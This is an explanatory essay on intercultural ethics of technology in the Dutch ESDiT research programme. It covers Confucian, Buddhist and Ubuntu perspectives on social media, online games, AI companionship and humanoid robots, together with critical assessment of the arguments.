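# Intercultural ethics of technology in the Dutch ESDiT programme: Confucian and Ubuntu perspectives on AI and robots

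## Why ESDiT researchers call the ethics of technology parochial

Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT) is a Dutch research programme in philosophy that runs from January 2020 to December 2029. Its members study how new technologies, including AI and robots, change societies and unsettle the concepts people use to judge those changes. Some of them work on intercultural ethics, which brings the concepts and experience of more than one cultural tradition into dialogue. They hold that the ethics of technology has been parochial, meaning that it has assumed the concepts and concerns of Western societies apply to everyone. Their own studies draw on Confucian, Buddhist and African thought. Much of this work is about social media and games, and a smaller part is about robots and AI.

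### The programme and its intercultural track

Most of ESDiT's money comes from Gravitation, a Dutch education ministry scheme that the Dutch Research Council (NWO) supervises. According to the University of Twente's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*, the ministry awarded €17.9 million in 2019, its first Gravitation grant to a philosophy project. Matching funds from the participating institutions bring the budget to €27 million. The philosopher Philip Brey led the application from Twente, with colleagues at Delft, Utrecht and Eindhoven. Wageningen University, Leiden University and University Medical Center Utrecht also take part.

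TU Delft's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* groups the programme's subjects into digital technologies (AI, robotics, social media, blockchain), bio- and brain technologies such as gene editing, and environmental technologies such as climate engineering. TU Delft's original project description sets out research lines on human beings, nature and society, and a fourth to combine the results. It does not mention non-Western thought. The founders were instead worried that the field had split into separate ethics for separate technologies.

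Intercultural work began alongside ESDiT's research lines. TU Delft's 2021 advertisement for a doctoral post, *Confucianism and Ethics of Technology*, placed the post between the line on society and an "Intercultural philosophy group" for researchers using Chinese, African, Buddhist or Indigenous philosophy. The consortium then announced an online conference for January 2022, ESDiT's *Intercultural Ethics and Technology*, to set up a dialogue between ethical frameworks from different cultures. By 2024 the group had become a track. TU Delft's *PhD Position on Intercultural Perspectives on the Ethics of Existential Risk* belonged both to the synthesis line and to an "intercultural track that cross-cuts through the whole program", so intercultural ethics had no line of its own at that date.

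ESDiT has since reorganised. Utrecht University's *PhD in Ethics and/or Political Philosophy* reported nine research lines and more than 130 researchers in 2025, as did a Twente vacancy that University Positions carried in 2026. Neither names all nine lines, so the 2024 vacancy is still the clearest statement of where the intercultural work fits in the programme.

### Social and conceptual disruption

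In *Interview with Philip Brey* (Rueda Etxebarria and Ausín, 2021), Brey defines the programme's central term, "socially disruptive technology", as a technology that changes life well beyond the practice it was designed for. It alters everyday routines, institutions and the organisation of work, and sometimes fundamental beliefs and rights. Brey's historical examples are the printing press, the steam engine and the internet. By the time of the interview, the programme had identified sixty present-day candidates, including genome editing and blockchain.

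Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues give a fuller account in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the programme's 2023 textbook. They distinguish their subject from "disruptive innovation" in business, where a new product makes older companies obsolete. Their example is the contraceptive pill. Once women could reliably delay pregnancy, long years of study became feasible, and the proportion of women in law and medicine rose sharply. People also married later, even those who never took the pill.

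Some technologies go further and disrupt concepts. Van de Poel and colleagues use the term "conceptual disruption" for a challenge to what a concept means that may lead people to revise it. Often, people no longer know how to classify what is in front of them. The standard example is brain death. In the middle of the twentieth century, mechanical ventilators kept some patients breathing and their hearts beating, though they showed no responsiveness or brain activity. It was unclear whether these patients were alive, because they had some typical marks of a living person and some of a dead one. The answer affected whether surgeons could use their organs for transplantation. A medical committee considered several solutions, including a new definition of death, and proposed the separate concept of brain death. Instead of revising a concept, people may also have good reasons to keep it as it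 is or only make it more precise.

The textbook sorts such cases into three types. In a conceptual gap, no existing concept properly fits a new thing. For example, people feel upset when they see a humanoid robot kicked, but they have traditionally reserved "person" and "agent" for humans. In a conceptual overlap, conflicting concepts fit the same thing, as "natural" and "artificial" both fit a genetically modified tomato. In a conceptual misalignment, a concept comes to conflict with people's values or their other concepts. If responsibility requires control, for instance, perhaps nobody is responsible when an autonomous drone strikes civilians by mistake, which conflicts with the conviction that somebody should be.

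### The argument that the field is parochial

In section 1.4 of the same chapter, Elena Ziliotti argues for an intercultural ethics. Ziliotti is an assistant professor at Delft who works on Confucian and Western political theory. According to TU Delft's *Dr. E. (Elena) Ziliotti*, she received a joint doctorate from King's College London and the National University of Singapore in 2018, then held a fellowship at Wuhan University. Her book *Meritocratic democracy* (2024) combines Western democratic theory with Confucian thinking about political leadership.

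Her argument starts from the definition of disruption. To disrupt is to stop something from going on as before, so whether a technology is disruptive depends on what was there before: a particular society, its practices and its concepts. The ventilator caused trouble for people whose concept of death took in both the heart and the mind. People who tied death to the last breath alone would have met the same machine with a different puzzle, or perhaps with none. This premise is hard to deny, and it is weaker than it may look. It is a claim about where disruptions occur, and somebody who accepts it can still think that some concepts of death are better than others. (It also speaks of "a society" as if each had one set of concepts, a simplification that Ziliotti's later work on "normative hybridity", the mixing of traditions within a society, corrects.)

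Ziliotti writes that philosophers discussing disruption have too often tacitly started from their own society and conceptual framework. She says that concepts that grew out of European history have dominated the field for decades, and that many students and scholars have come to treat "Western philosophy" as the definition of philosophy. She cites no survey. Alessio Gerola, a philosopher at Wageningen, recalls that none of the mandatory readings in Twente's philosophy of technology course went outside the Western canon, and that raising the Japanese philosopher Nishida Kitaro in class felt lonely at first. TU Delft's 2021 job advertisement described most theories in the area as Western and comparatively individualistic. One student's memory and a job advertisement are thin evidence for a claim about a whole discipline, but they come from the institutions under criticism, which had little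 reason to exaggerate the fault.

In the third premise, Ziliotti distinguishes two faults in this habit. Philosophers who discuss only the problems of Western societies amplify Eurocentrism. Worse, philosophers who assume that Western norms apply to nearly all human beings perpetuate coloniality, the suppression of other peoples' ways of knowing that continues after colonial rule ends. For this idea she relies on the philosopher Kwasi Wiredu and on two theorists of coloniality, Walter Mignolo and Aníbal Quijano. The distinction matters in practice because a researcher who studies Kenyan or Indonesian technology users entirely through Western norms avoids the first fault but still commits the second.

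She concludes that the pressing question is no longer whether to make philosophical debate more plural but how. As worded, this conclusion relies on the "momentum" of movements to decolonise and deparochialise philosophy. The fact that many people want a change doesn't show that they are right, so her earlier premises have to support the conclusion.

### Accuracy and justice

ESDiT researchers who call the ethics of technology parochial are making two complaints, which need different support. The first, about accuracy, is that philosophers who use only Western concepts will miss disruptions or misjudge how large they are. The second, about justice, is that the field has shut out traditions that deserve a hearing.

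The accuracy complaint holds only if societies differ in the concepts that a technology affects and Western analysis misses the difference. This can't be shown in general, only through individual cases in which someone identified a disruption with the help of another tradition or another society's experience and could not have done so otherwise. The complaint is weaker wherever a Western author already has an equivalent concept. It doesn't depend on any claim about colonialism, because an analysis that misses a disruption is incomplete whatever the reason for the omission.

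The justice complaint could be valid even if philosophers had missed nothing of value. It requires evidence that the exclusion is real and a reason to think it wrongful, since every discipline leaves most of human thought off its reading lists. Scholars who appeal to coloniality hold that the neglect is wrongful because it continues an older suppression. This is a historical claim about why Western philosophers read what they read, and in section 1.4 Ziliotti cites other scholars for it rather than arguing for it herself.

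The remedies also differ. Someone concerned only with accuracy would consult Confucian or African thought only when it seemed likely to reveal something, while someone concerned with justice would want changes in who teaches, who publishes and whose questions count. Gerola's hopes for the 2022 conference reflected both concerns. Gerola wanted philosophers to spot their own blind spots and to give a voice to people whom mainstream debate had marginalised.

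### Two strategies

Ziliotti proposes two approaches, which she regards as complementary. A researcher can use another culture's experience to see the full extent of a disruption while still describing it in familiar terms, or ask how a technology affects non-Western concepts themselves.

Her example of using another culture's experience is political debate in Africa, and it concerns social media, not AI as such. The later textbook chapter *Social Media and Democracy* (Ziliotti, 2023) gives the details. It examines two concepts that democratic theory links. The public sphere is the space in which citizens exchange opinions and work out what their common problems are. The demos is the people who rule, which in a modern democracy means the country's citizens. Government by the people presupposes that the two roughly coincide, so that those who form the opinions also govern themselves by them.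 Social media makes them coincide less, because foreigners, foreign companies and campaign groups can now join a country's political debate on nearly the same footing as its citizens. This creates a conceptual misalignment between a public sphere that has become international and a demos that is still national.

In section 1.4, Ziliotti describes many African communities where political debate takes place on digital infrastructure that foreigners own and national institutions have very little power to check. An American who worries about Facebook can at least appeal to the legislature of the country where the company is based, but a Zimbabwean cannot. The misalignment is much harder to overlook in these communities, because the participants, the owners and the effective regulators may all be outside the demos.

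Ziliotti's one detailed African case is less gloomy than this suggests. In January 2013 an anonymous Facebook page called Baba Jukwa began reporting state corruption in Zimbabwe, and gained more than 100,000 followers. The government reportedly campaigned hard to identify the author and approached Facebook, without success. The case confirms that a state may be unable to control where its citizens argue about politics, but it also shows, as Ziliotti notes, that this lack of control can protect them.

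The example gives the accuracy complaint moderately strong support. African experience makes the misalignment easier to see and suggests that it is larger than it would otherwise appear. But most of the chapter's reasoning about the public sphere and the demos is general, with illustrations from many parts of the world, and the media scholar Ingrid Volkmer had already proposed rethinking the public sphere for a globalised world in 2014. Ziliotti claims in section 1.4 that some disruptions would be "harder or impossible" to identify without such experience, and this case supports the weaker claim that they would be harder to identify.

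Writers outside the programme have applied this idea to AI. Kujenga Amani's *Digital Repression* (2024), an essay on democratic transitions and peacebuilding in Africa, treats technology as a central tool of the "coloniality of knowledge" and blames AI-powered political influencers and foreign election-management systems for helping to install autocrats. This criticism concerns power over elections, and showing that the same systems disrupt a concept would require a further argument.

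In Ziliotti's other strategy, the researcher starts from a concept that matters in a non-Western tradition and asks whether technology threatens it, regardless of what Western philosophers think of the matter. Section 1.4 gives an Ubuntu example, that social robots could crowd out the human relations through which a person develops morally, and mentions Buddhist work on attention as a similar resource. The social media chapter gives a Confucian example. Several theorists of Confucian democracy, including Sungmoon Kim and Tan Sor-hoon, understand democracy as a way of life in which people cultivate themselves through a community's shared experience. Ziliotti asks whether this way of life can survive if social media spreads that experience across the globe. TU Delft raised a similar question about AI in 2021. It asked applicants whether digital surveillance and facial recognition hinder or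 help people's moral cultivation, whereas a Western critic of facial recognition would more likely begin with privacy.

The theorists in the Confucian case built their view partly on its resemblance to that of the American philosopher John Dewey, who also thought that people develop through the life of a local community. A philosopher who had read only Dewey could have raised much the same worry about social media. This is a serious difficulty for the accuracy complaint, but it hardly affects the justice complaint, because Confucian ideas are still gaining a place in the debate in their own right.

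Elsewhere in the chapter, van de Poel and colleagues use non-Western thought to repair a Western concept, democratic representation, which fits neither strategy neatly. Climate engineering may affect future generations and whole ecosystems, which cannot vote. Ubuntu ethics can include ancestors and future generations in the moral community, and Maori ethics offers a basis for the rights of ecosystems, so both might help philosophers rethink whom a democracy should represent.

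Ziliotti concedes that the textbook's later chapters often discuss disruption from a more Western perspective. She and her co-authors do not believe that the book is "immune to Eurocentrism" or that it gives an objective view of conceptual disruption. She offers the two strategies as a step towards a "more respectful and effective" method.

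## Confucian and Buddhist assessments of digital technology and AI

Only one of the Confucian studies below, a dissertation chapter on concepts such as friendship, is mainly about AI. All of them share the Confucian view that people live well or badly through their relationships with others.

### Wellbeing online

In *Living Well Together Online*, Dennis and Ziliotti (2022) examine how social media affects "digital wellbeing", or how well people live with digital technology. They argue that theories centred on the individual solve only part of the problem. Such theories help us understand self-control online. If someone keeps scrolling long after they meant to stop, for example, one can compare the habit with their pleasures or goals and recommend a limit. But platforms also connect people, and someone with perfect self-control may still have poor relationships there.

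Dennis and Ziliotti use Confucian ethics to understand these connections. It holds that individuals need wider social structures, such as family and society, to flourish. Confucian role ethics adds that people's roles in their relationships define who they are, and that people can learn to fulfil these roles better. Social media makes this harder because it lets people instantly form relationships with others they hardly know, without the physical and social cues that usually indicate what sort of relationship it is. Limiting screen time does not address this problem. A platform would have to help its users understand their roles towards each other, and the article ends with the Confucian ideas that Dennis and Ziliotti find most promising for designing such a platform.

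Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher at Hong Kong Baptist University, proposed redesigning social media around Confucian values in 2013. In 2021 Wong applied Neo-Confucian thought, a later revival of the tradition, to an AI case that Sta. Maria (2025) discusses in *Confucian Philosophy for the Digital Good Life*. An online job board's algorithm classifies Jack's and Bob's profiles as similar and shows them similar vacancies. If Jack searches for easy jobs below his abilities, Bob may see advertisements that are useless to him. Wong concludes that Jack shares responsibility for what Bob sees, and should learn roughly how the algorithm works and search with people like Bob in mind.

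Sta. Maria uses the case against three Western theories, which identify wellbeing with pleasure, with satisfied desires or with a list of objective goods. All three take the individual as the subject of wellbeing, so they might overlook the harm to Bob or even encourage it. On the Confucian view, Bob's good is part of what it means for Jack to live a good life. (Sta. Maria accepts that other traditions, including Ubuntu, may also have relational views.)

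This seems unfair to the Western theories. A theory of wellbeing is about what makes a life go well for the person living it, and what that person owes to others is a separate question. Sta. Maria traces the pleasure theory to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, utilitarians who thought that everyone's pleasure counts, so they could easily have criticised Jack. The Confucian claim that Jack himself lives less well if he neglects Bob is more demanding. It also puts a heavy burden on Jack, who can't see Bob, when the owners of the job board could simply change the algorithm.

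Buddhist thought suggests a different problem with relying on self-control. Critics of the "attention economy", the business model that treats attention as a commodity, often describe attention as a resource that each person should be free to use as they like. In Buddhist ethics, attention is a practice that people can do well or badly. Three parts of the eightfold path describe the training. Right effort means telling wholesome states of mind from unwholesome ones and cultivating the former. Right concentration interrupts craving, and right mindfulness keeps in view both the present situation and the purpose of the practice. A person could therefore have full control over what they watch and still attend badly, because the craving that an app exploits is their own. Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending. A manifesto*, start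 from Buddhist philosophy and call for an "ecology of attending", which takes in the whole setting in which people pay attention. Fortney (2025), in *The Attention Economy and the Right to Attention*, draws on Theravāda and Mahāyāna texts to argue that people have more than a right to direct their attention as they wish. These ideas are hard to build into a product, because designers would need a view about which states of mind are wholesome, and an app that made the effort for its users would not train their attention.

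### Toxic behaviour in League of Legends

Sta. Maria and Ziliotti (2022), in *Addressing Online Gaming Toxicity from a Confucian Perspective*, turn Confucian ideas into specific design changes. Their case is League of Legends, an online game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. The game is notorious for "toxic" behaviour, meaning abuse of other players and disruptive play that breaks its rules and norms. The study concerns relations between human players, not AI.

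In ranked matches, each player has a personal position on a ladder of nine tiers, from Iron to Challenger. Players climb by winning and drop by losing, but they play in teams that change from one match to the next, so someone who plays well can lose rank because a stranger played badly. A single mistake can also hurt the team, because when a player's character (a "champion") dies, the enemy gains money and experience, which makes further defeats more likely. Teammates may not care equally about the result, since one may need a single win for promotion while the rest need several.

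Sta. Maria and Ziliotti argue that these rules encourage players to see their teammates as means to a higher rank, and to turn on them when they make mistakes. Much of this argument comes from a 2020 study by Yubo Kou, in which a newcomer to ranked play described a teammate who insulted them and wanted to report them after one death. Sta. Maria and Ziliotti also cite a 2014 study that found more toxicity among players of ranked games than among players of normal matches. That finding fits their account but doesn't isolate the effect of the ladder, because more competitive people may choose ranked games. Following Philip Brey, they claim only that the design makes some behaviour more probable, not that it determines how people behave.

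So far none of this is specifically Confucian. The Confucian part of the study is an account of which virtues the game makes it harder to develop:

- *Ren* (benevolence or humaneness) is the supreme virtue. A person who has it cares for others as for themselves.
- *Shu* (sympathetic understanding) is the method by which a person attains *ren*. It means imagining another person's thoughts and feelings, then imagining oneself in that person's place and caring for them as one would for oneself.
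- *He* (harmony) is a unity in which differences complement each other. A classical text compares it to a stew, in which strong flavours balance without any of them overpowering the rest.

The first complaint is that players must kill to win in League, and an announcer celebrates the kills with growing excitement, from "double kill" up to "penta kill". The early Confucians Mencius and Xunzi both held that a virtuous person would not take an innocent life even to gain the whole world. This complaint is the weakest part of the diagnosis, because champions soon come back to life, and Sta. Maria and Ziliotti admit that the effect on players' attitudes to human life is hard to establish.

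Their argument about *shu* is better. Imagining how a teammate feels takes time and attention, especially for people new to the exercise, and a player who stops concentrating for a few seconds may be ambushed. The ladder also gives players a reason to look down on those below them, which leaves little motivation to imagine being in their place. Since *shu* is the way to *ren*, these obstacles hinder both. Sta. Maria and Ziliotti object to an attitude so instrumental that it makes players rude and inconsiderate, not to instrumental relationships as such, which Confucian ethics allows.

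Harmony requires openness to difference and patience with people who don't yet fit in. Fear of losing discourages both. Ranked players tend to insist on conventional ways of playing, and some quit a match as soon as they see a teammate has picked an unusual champion.

Sta. Maria and Ziliotti propose three changes to the game, each with a classical model. When King Xuan confessed to Mencius that he was too fond of courage and wealth, Mencius told him to use his courage against injustice and his love of wealth to enrich his people, rather than suppress these desires. Similarly, the game could keep the display of skill but drop the killing. A defeated champion would weaken and "retreat", the announcer would call out "wins", and the game would record how often players saved their teammates.

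The second change applies *shu*. After a match, the game would invite a player reported for abuse to rewatch the incident from the point of view of those who complained, and to answer questions about how those players had felt. If invitations failed, the game could make this a condition of playing again. The third change comes from *li*, or ritual. Confucius describes gentlemen who bow to each other before an archery contest and drink toasts afterwards. Players would likewise send a friendly or constructive message to at least one teammate and one opponent before and after each match.

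Sta. Maria and Ziliotti did not test any of these changes on players. The nearest evidence in Sta. Maria's dissertation is a 2022 experiment by Saveski and colleagues, who showed Twitter users posts from their political opponents. Users who first saw a reminder to recall a disagreement with a friend were more likely to understand why the other side held its views. This gives some reason to think that a prompt can encourage sympathy, but reading a stranger's post is very different from losing a match because of a teammate. Compulsory praise could easily turn into sarcasm. More importantly, none of the three changes alters the individual ladder, which the study treats as a main source of the trouble.

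The study uses a "Confucian-inspired" method, a term it takes from Dennis and Ziliotti, in which designers draw on Confucian ideals without imposing specific Confucian moral doctrines on a product. This matters because most League players are not Confucians, and a design that required them to accept Confucian teaching would be hard to justify in a pluralist society. A player can benefit from rewatching a match without having heard of *shu*. But proposals that are more widely acceptable also depend less on Confucianism. Someone with no knowledge of the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, could have suggested that players greet each other before a match, as athletes in many sports do.

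### Conceptual resilience and AI

Sta. Maria defended the dissertation at Delft in December 2025. Besides the League study, it covers political polarisation on social media and mindfulness apps that treat stress as a purely personal failing. In the chapter on AI, Sta. Maria and Samuela Marchiori discuss conceptual disruption.

Privacy is one of Sta. Maria and Marchiori's examples. AI systems sort people into temporary groups and make decisions using data about the group. The usual concept of privacy protects individuals, so it may fail to protect the members of such a group. Brent Mittelstadt has responded with a new concept, "group privacy". Sta. Maria and Marchiori call this kind of response "curative", because it comes after the disruption. They would rather prevent disruption by designing concepts with "conceptual resilience", the ability to keep functioning adequately under pressure.

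A concept can be resilient in two ways. In "conceptual-resilience-as-immutability", it survives because it doesn't change. The example is Björn Lundgren's definition of information security, under which a system is secure for a stakeholder if and only if every agent has just the appropriate access to every part of it, relative to that stakeholder. Lundgren argues that a future quantum computer able to break standard encryption would not be a counterexample, because people exposed to such a machine do not have appropriate access. The definition stays the same while the standard for appropriate access rises. The definition is hard to refute, but judging whether a particular system is secure still requires working out what "appropriate" means.

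In "conceptual-resilience-as-adaptation", a concept survives by changing. For this idea, Sta. Maria and Marchiori draw on the *Analects*, in which Confucius never defines *ren*. When Fan Chi asks about it, Confucius answers, "Care for others." He tells Sima Niu, who talks too much, that a good person is hesitant to speak. Commentators have explained this by saying that Confucius wanted to help each student improve, not to state a theory, and that *ren* may be too broad to define.

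From this Sta. Maria and Marchiori develop the "indicative concept", which points to features of a thing that matter in a particular context and leaves others open. Its purpose is to help people live well, and this limits what it can contain. For instance, if being manipulated isn't part of a good life, it can't be part of friendship either. New content should also connect substantially with what the concept already includes, and people who disagree about a change should use *shu* to understand why others want it.

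They think that each kind of resilience suits different AI issues. Law needs stable terms so that people can know their rights and duties, so the EU's AI Act defines "AI system" in detail. Ethical debates about new technology may need more flexible concepts. Their main example is whether an AI can be a friend. Philosophers who follow Aristotle usually deny or doubt this, on the grounds that friends must wish each other well and AI has no inner life with which to do so. Others reply that AI companionship could help people whom trauma, disfigurement or isolation keeps from making human friends. A Confucian might put less weight on inner life and more on whether the AI behaves as a friend should. If "friend" were an indicative concept, it could include all these views as partial descriptions, each useful in its own context.

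A flexible concept of friendship would make the debate more tolerant, and philosophers would not tell people who value an AI companion that they are misusing the word "friend". But many of these people want to know whether a chatbot cares about them, and that depends on the chatbot rather than on how friendship is defined. The proposal also depends heavily on whether AI companionship is good for people. The chapter offers cases in which it might be, but no study of users. By the proposal's own standard, a companion app that manipulated lonely people into paying for more conversation would not count as a friend.

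Sta. Maria and Marchiori raise further problems themselves. If people have to debate whether to give a concept new content, the concept may already have been disrupted, which resilience was supposed to prevent. It is also unclear whether a concept that broke down in one context but worked in another would count as resilient. A third problem is that indicative concepts resemble Wittgenstein's "family resemblance" concepts, whose instances overlap in various ways without sharing a single defining feature. Sta. Maria and Marchiori answer that indicative concepts have an ethical purpose, but leave open whether they are just a special case of Wittgenstein's.

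### Corporate power and social hierarchy

Bay (2021), in *Four challenges to Confucian virtue ethics in technology*, criticises earlier work in this field. Morten Bay, a communication scholar at the University of Southern California, argues that the literature has not dealt adequately with four issues:

1. whether Confucian virtue ethics is applicable to technology overall;
2. problems of collective ethics;
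3. "epistemic overconfidence" in technology corporations, or too much faith in their own knowledge;
4. the risk that adopting Confucian virtue ethics would amplify this overconfidence.

Bay fears that the results could include stronger hierarchies, more collection of personal data and harm to democracy. Bay doesn't reject Confucian ethics outright, but wants answers before anyone uses it in ethics guidelines or regulation.

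The applicability challenge affects the League study and any other attempt to use Confucian ideas in a mixed society. Calling the design "Confucian-inspired" is a fair reply, but it makes the proposals less distinctive. Collective ethics is a more pressing issue for Dennis and Ziliotti, because an ethics that ties a person's good to family, society and nation needs an account of what happens when the group's interests conflict with the person's. They could reply that Confucian harmony does not mean uniformity. Sta. Maria's dissertation also starts from the assumption that all humans have equal rights and dignity, which protects individuals, but this assumption comes from the prevailing international consensus rather than from Confucius.

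The two challenges about overconfidence are harder to answer. In the League proposal, the game's owner would run the system that makes players reflect on their conduct. The dissertation's chapter on polarisation, written with Sabine Roeser, suggests a badge for "responsible" commenters and tentatively proposes that an AI algorithm could decide who gets it. Sta. Maria and Roeser acknowledge that this raises many other problems, which they leave to design experts. They also say that the owners of social media platforms should be moral exemplars. They mean this as a criticism of present owners, in the spirit of Mencius rebuking kings, but owners who already think they are wise might take it as approval. Independent testing and optional features would reduce the danger. Sta. Maria calls for such testing, and users could cancel some of the prompts the dissertation proposes.

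*Questions for Hierarchical Confucianism* (Ziliotti 2022), a paper from the programme, addresses Bay's worry about hierarchy. It argues against Daniel Bell, Wang Pei and Tongdong Bai, who defend some inequalities of social status on Confucian grounds. They claim that such hierarchies can improve material wellbeing, moral development and political order. Ziliotti asks whether hierarchies actually have these benefits today, but does not dispute how Bell, Wang and Bai read the classics.

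On material wellbeing, she cites the Whitehall studies of British civil servants, the first of which followed 17,530 men and found persistent differences in health between social classes. In a survey of 67,185 South Korean students, those who saw their own status as low were more likely to report poor health. She knows of no comparable research on Chinese populations, which is a serious gap because Bell and Wang are writing about China. On moral development, she argues that low status damages self-esteem and causes paralysing shame, so people at the bottom may lack the will to improve themselves. She concedes that nobody has established a causal link between self-esteem and moral cultivation. On political order, she distinguishes differences in function from differences in status. A society can give some people more power to decide, as representative democracies do, without treating them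 as superior.

The evidence about health is largely correlational, and Bell and Wang could reply that they never defended hierarchies like the British civil service. Still, the evidence puts the burden of proof on them, because they claim that hierarchy benefits those at the bottom. The distinction between function and status also helps Dennis and Ziliotti, because a platform can give a moderator and an ordinary user different roles without ranking them as people.

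Her argument is awkward for the League study. Bai defends a hierarchy in which people earn their position and those lower down feel inspired to rise. League's ladder is also open to everyone and rewards merit, though only at a game, yet some players call those in the Bronze tier "monkeys or apes". If visible status does this kind of damage, the obvious remedy would be to hide players' ranks from each other, but Sta. Maria and Ziliotti do not propose this.

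## Ubuntu assessments of robots and AI

Researchers have used Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy, to assess humanoid robots, generative AI and the international debate on AI ethics. Most start from Ubuntu's account of what it is to be a person.

### Becoming a person through others

The Zulu word "ubuntu" has no exact English equivalent. *Nineteenth-Century Ubuntu* (Chigumadzi 2024) gives its central maxim as *umuntu ngumuntu ngabanye abantu*, "a person is a person through others". English-language writers often use "I am because we are" instead, adapted from a similar sentence by the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti.

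The maxim combines a description with a moral claim. The description is that people become who they are through others, and learn of their own existence and duties only in relation to others. The moral claim is that people ought to become "more fully human" by relating to others with traits such as generosity, compassion and hospitality, which they can do well or badly. The description doesn't prove the moral claim, because communities form bullies as well as kind people.

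*Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood* (Wareham, 2023) illustrates the moral sense of personhood with a story about President Kaunda of Zambia, who said that Margaret Thatcher was "truly a person". Kaunda meant this as high praise, but it confused guests who thought every human being was a person. Wareham calls Kaunda's usage "perfectionist", because it treats personhood as a form of excellence. A "threshold" account instead sets the minimum a being must meet to have full moral status, including rights, which people keep even if they fall short of excellence. This distinction is especially important in South Africa, where apartheid shaped who was "recognised as fully human" (Rennie Naidoo, *Could AI create a new form of inequality in South Africa?*, Wits University, 2026).

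### Friedman on humanoid robots

Friedman (2022), in *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots*, applies the perfectionist account to robots that engineers design to look and act like people. The paper's example is Chuck, a Texan in a 2019 documentary, who shares morning coffee and a road trip with Harmony, a humanoid robot, as if they were becoming a couple. Cindy Friedman, who wrote the paper at Utrecht University, argues as follows:

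1. People become more fully human through humane relations with other human beings.
2. Nobody can have a humane relation with a humanoid robot.
3. So nobody can become more fully human through relations with humanoid robots alone.
4. People have limited time for social bonds, so bonds with robots can crowd out bonds with people.
5. When this happens, people have fewer chances to develop morally and may fail in their duty to do so.

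Friedman defends the second premise with three marks of humane relations: equality, reciprocity and solidarity. Harmony is not Chuck's equal, because she does not belong to his species or have human capacities, and people can buy and sell her. Their relation is not reciprocal, because Chuck may care for Harmony but she only simulates caring for him. Solidarity fails for a similar reason, because it requires emotional investment in how someone else's life goes.

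The concern about "crowding out" is with individuals who see much less of other people because they regularly interact with a humanoid robot. Friedman thinks it fairly unlikely that robots will replace all human contact for everyone.

Some robots might instead encourage people to interact with each other. Kaspar is a robot meant to make autistic children more open to social interaction, and studies in a community of older adults found that social robots prompted conversations between residents. Friedman accepts that robots can help in this way but argues that any moral growth would still come from the human relations that follow. Kaspar's own team has worried that children might find the robot more comfortable than people and withdraw further.

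The second premise can be read in two ways, depending on what "human" means. Friedman writes that people can experience "genuinely human" equality, reciprocity and solidarity only with other human beings. If "human" refers to species, the premise is true almost by definition, however much robots improve, but Friedman would then need to explain why species matters so much. If it refers to capacities such as love and moral thought, the premise holds only while robots lack them. Friedman appeals to both species and capacities but restricts the argument to current robots, which makes the version about capacities easier to defend.

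The fourth step is a claim about how people behave, but Friedman gives no figures for how often robots displace human company. A widower whom nobody visits has little company to lose. Friedman's concern is also with the loss of humane relations, so someone who left a violent partner and then began a relationship with a robot might have lost nothing that would have helped them develop.

Western philosophers had already raised similar worries. John Danaher argued that people who get their pleasures from robots may become passive and less willing to act as responsible agents. Ubuntu adds a duty to keep developing through others. The philosopher Augustine Shutte, whom Friedman quotes, calls becoming more fully human our "deepest moral obligation". Chuck's situation would therefore be morally worrying even if he were perfectly happy and harmed nobody.

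In *The Ethics of Humanoid Robots*, a dissertation made up of several papers, Friedman (2025) asks more broadly how treating these robots as human affects people and their interactions with the robots. The dissertation's abstract does not mention Ubuntu. Friedman has also argued that humanoid robots, besides making people unsure whether to classify them as persons or agents, may change the norms of people's relations with technology, each other and themselves. Friedman wants to anticipate such changes while the robots are still rudimentary, because the harms of an established technology are hard to undo.

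Friedman focuses on humanoid robots because people bond more readily with machines that resemble them, but the point about reciprocity also applies to machines without bodies. Naidoo (2026), in *Can Ubuntu survive the age of AI?*, raises the same concern about conversational AI and asks what happens to care, obligation and community when machines mediate more relationships. Chatbots are far more common than humanoid robots, so the argument probably matters more for them in practice. Anyone applying it would still have to distinguish between a chatbot that someone talks to instead of their brother and one that helps them write to him.

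### Could a machine belong to the community?

In *The Ubuntu Robot* (2022), Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, imagines a robot that would fit into Ubuntu life. He starts from Wittgenstein's view that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities, and applies it to robots. For example, a robot that serves coffee must follow local customs for serving it, or people will think it doesn't work. In individualistic societies, designers build companion robots around the wishes of a single user. An "Ubuntu robot" would have a role in a family or community and take its goals from the group. It could be the same machine, used and trained differently.

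Coeckelbergh describes this robot as a member of the group, but only "to the extent that it is social at all", and doesn't claim that it could care about anyone. This doesn't necessarily contradict Friedman's second premise, because a machine can have a role in a household without returning its members' affection. Both philosophers are also suspicious of companion robots, which Coeckelbergh expects people to reject wherever they can still find companionship in their community.

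Coeckelbergh concludes that the West probably needs Ubuntu-inspired robotics more than Africa does, because it could help Westerners examine and change their individualism. He admits that a Western author who makes this proposal risks romanticising or appropriating Ubuntu, and adds that people from Ubuntu cultures should ideally have a say in how designers interpret it. Another problem is who speaks for the group. A robot that takes its goals from a family may in practice take them from the father, and one that protects a community's way of life could be used against members who want to live differently.

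Wareham asks whether an AI could itself be a person in the threshold sense. Some African accounts reserve personhood for human beings, which Wareham rejects as arbitrary unless they add a further justification. The paper therefore turns to Thaddeus Metz's account, on which full moral status depends on two capacities:

- A *subject* of harmonious relationships can think of itself and others as "we", cooperate towards shared ends and care how others' lives go.
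- An *object* of such relationships is a being that typical humans could include in a "we", sympathise with, and benefit or harm.

A rock is neither a subject nor an object. Many wild animals are objects but not subjects, because people can care about them but the animals do not return that care. Persons have both capacities to the highest degree. The account favours humans in practice, since people identify most easily with each other.

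Wareham thinks that an AI could meet both conditions. People already sympathise with fictional machines, such as the robot in the film *Chappie*, and treat some real robots as companions, so an AI could be an object. It is harder to establish that an AI could be a subject, because it might only simulate concern. Wareham replies that it is worse to deny moral status to a being that has it than to grant it to one that lacks it. Wareham also cites an argument that an unthinking device could pass a Turing test, in which a machine must converse like a human, only by storing more pieces of information than there are particles in the universe. If a machine consistently seemed to care, its concern would therefore probably be genuine.

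The second reply is less convincing now that chatbots write fluent, sympathetic messages without storing an answer to every possible remark. The impossibility of such a store is therefore little evidence of whether they feel anything. The first reply also leaves out a harm raised in Friedman's argument. If people wrongly accept a machine as a person, they may give it the time and affection they would otherwise have given to human beings.

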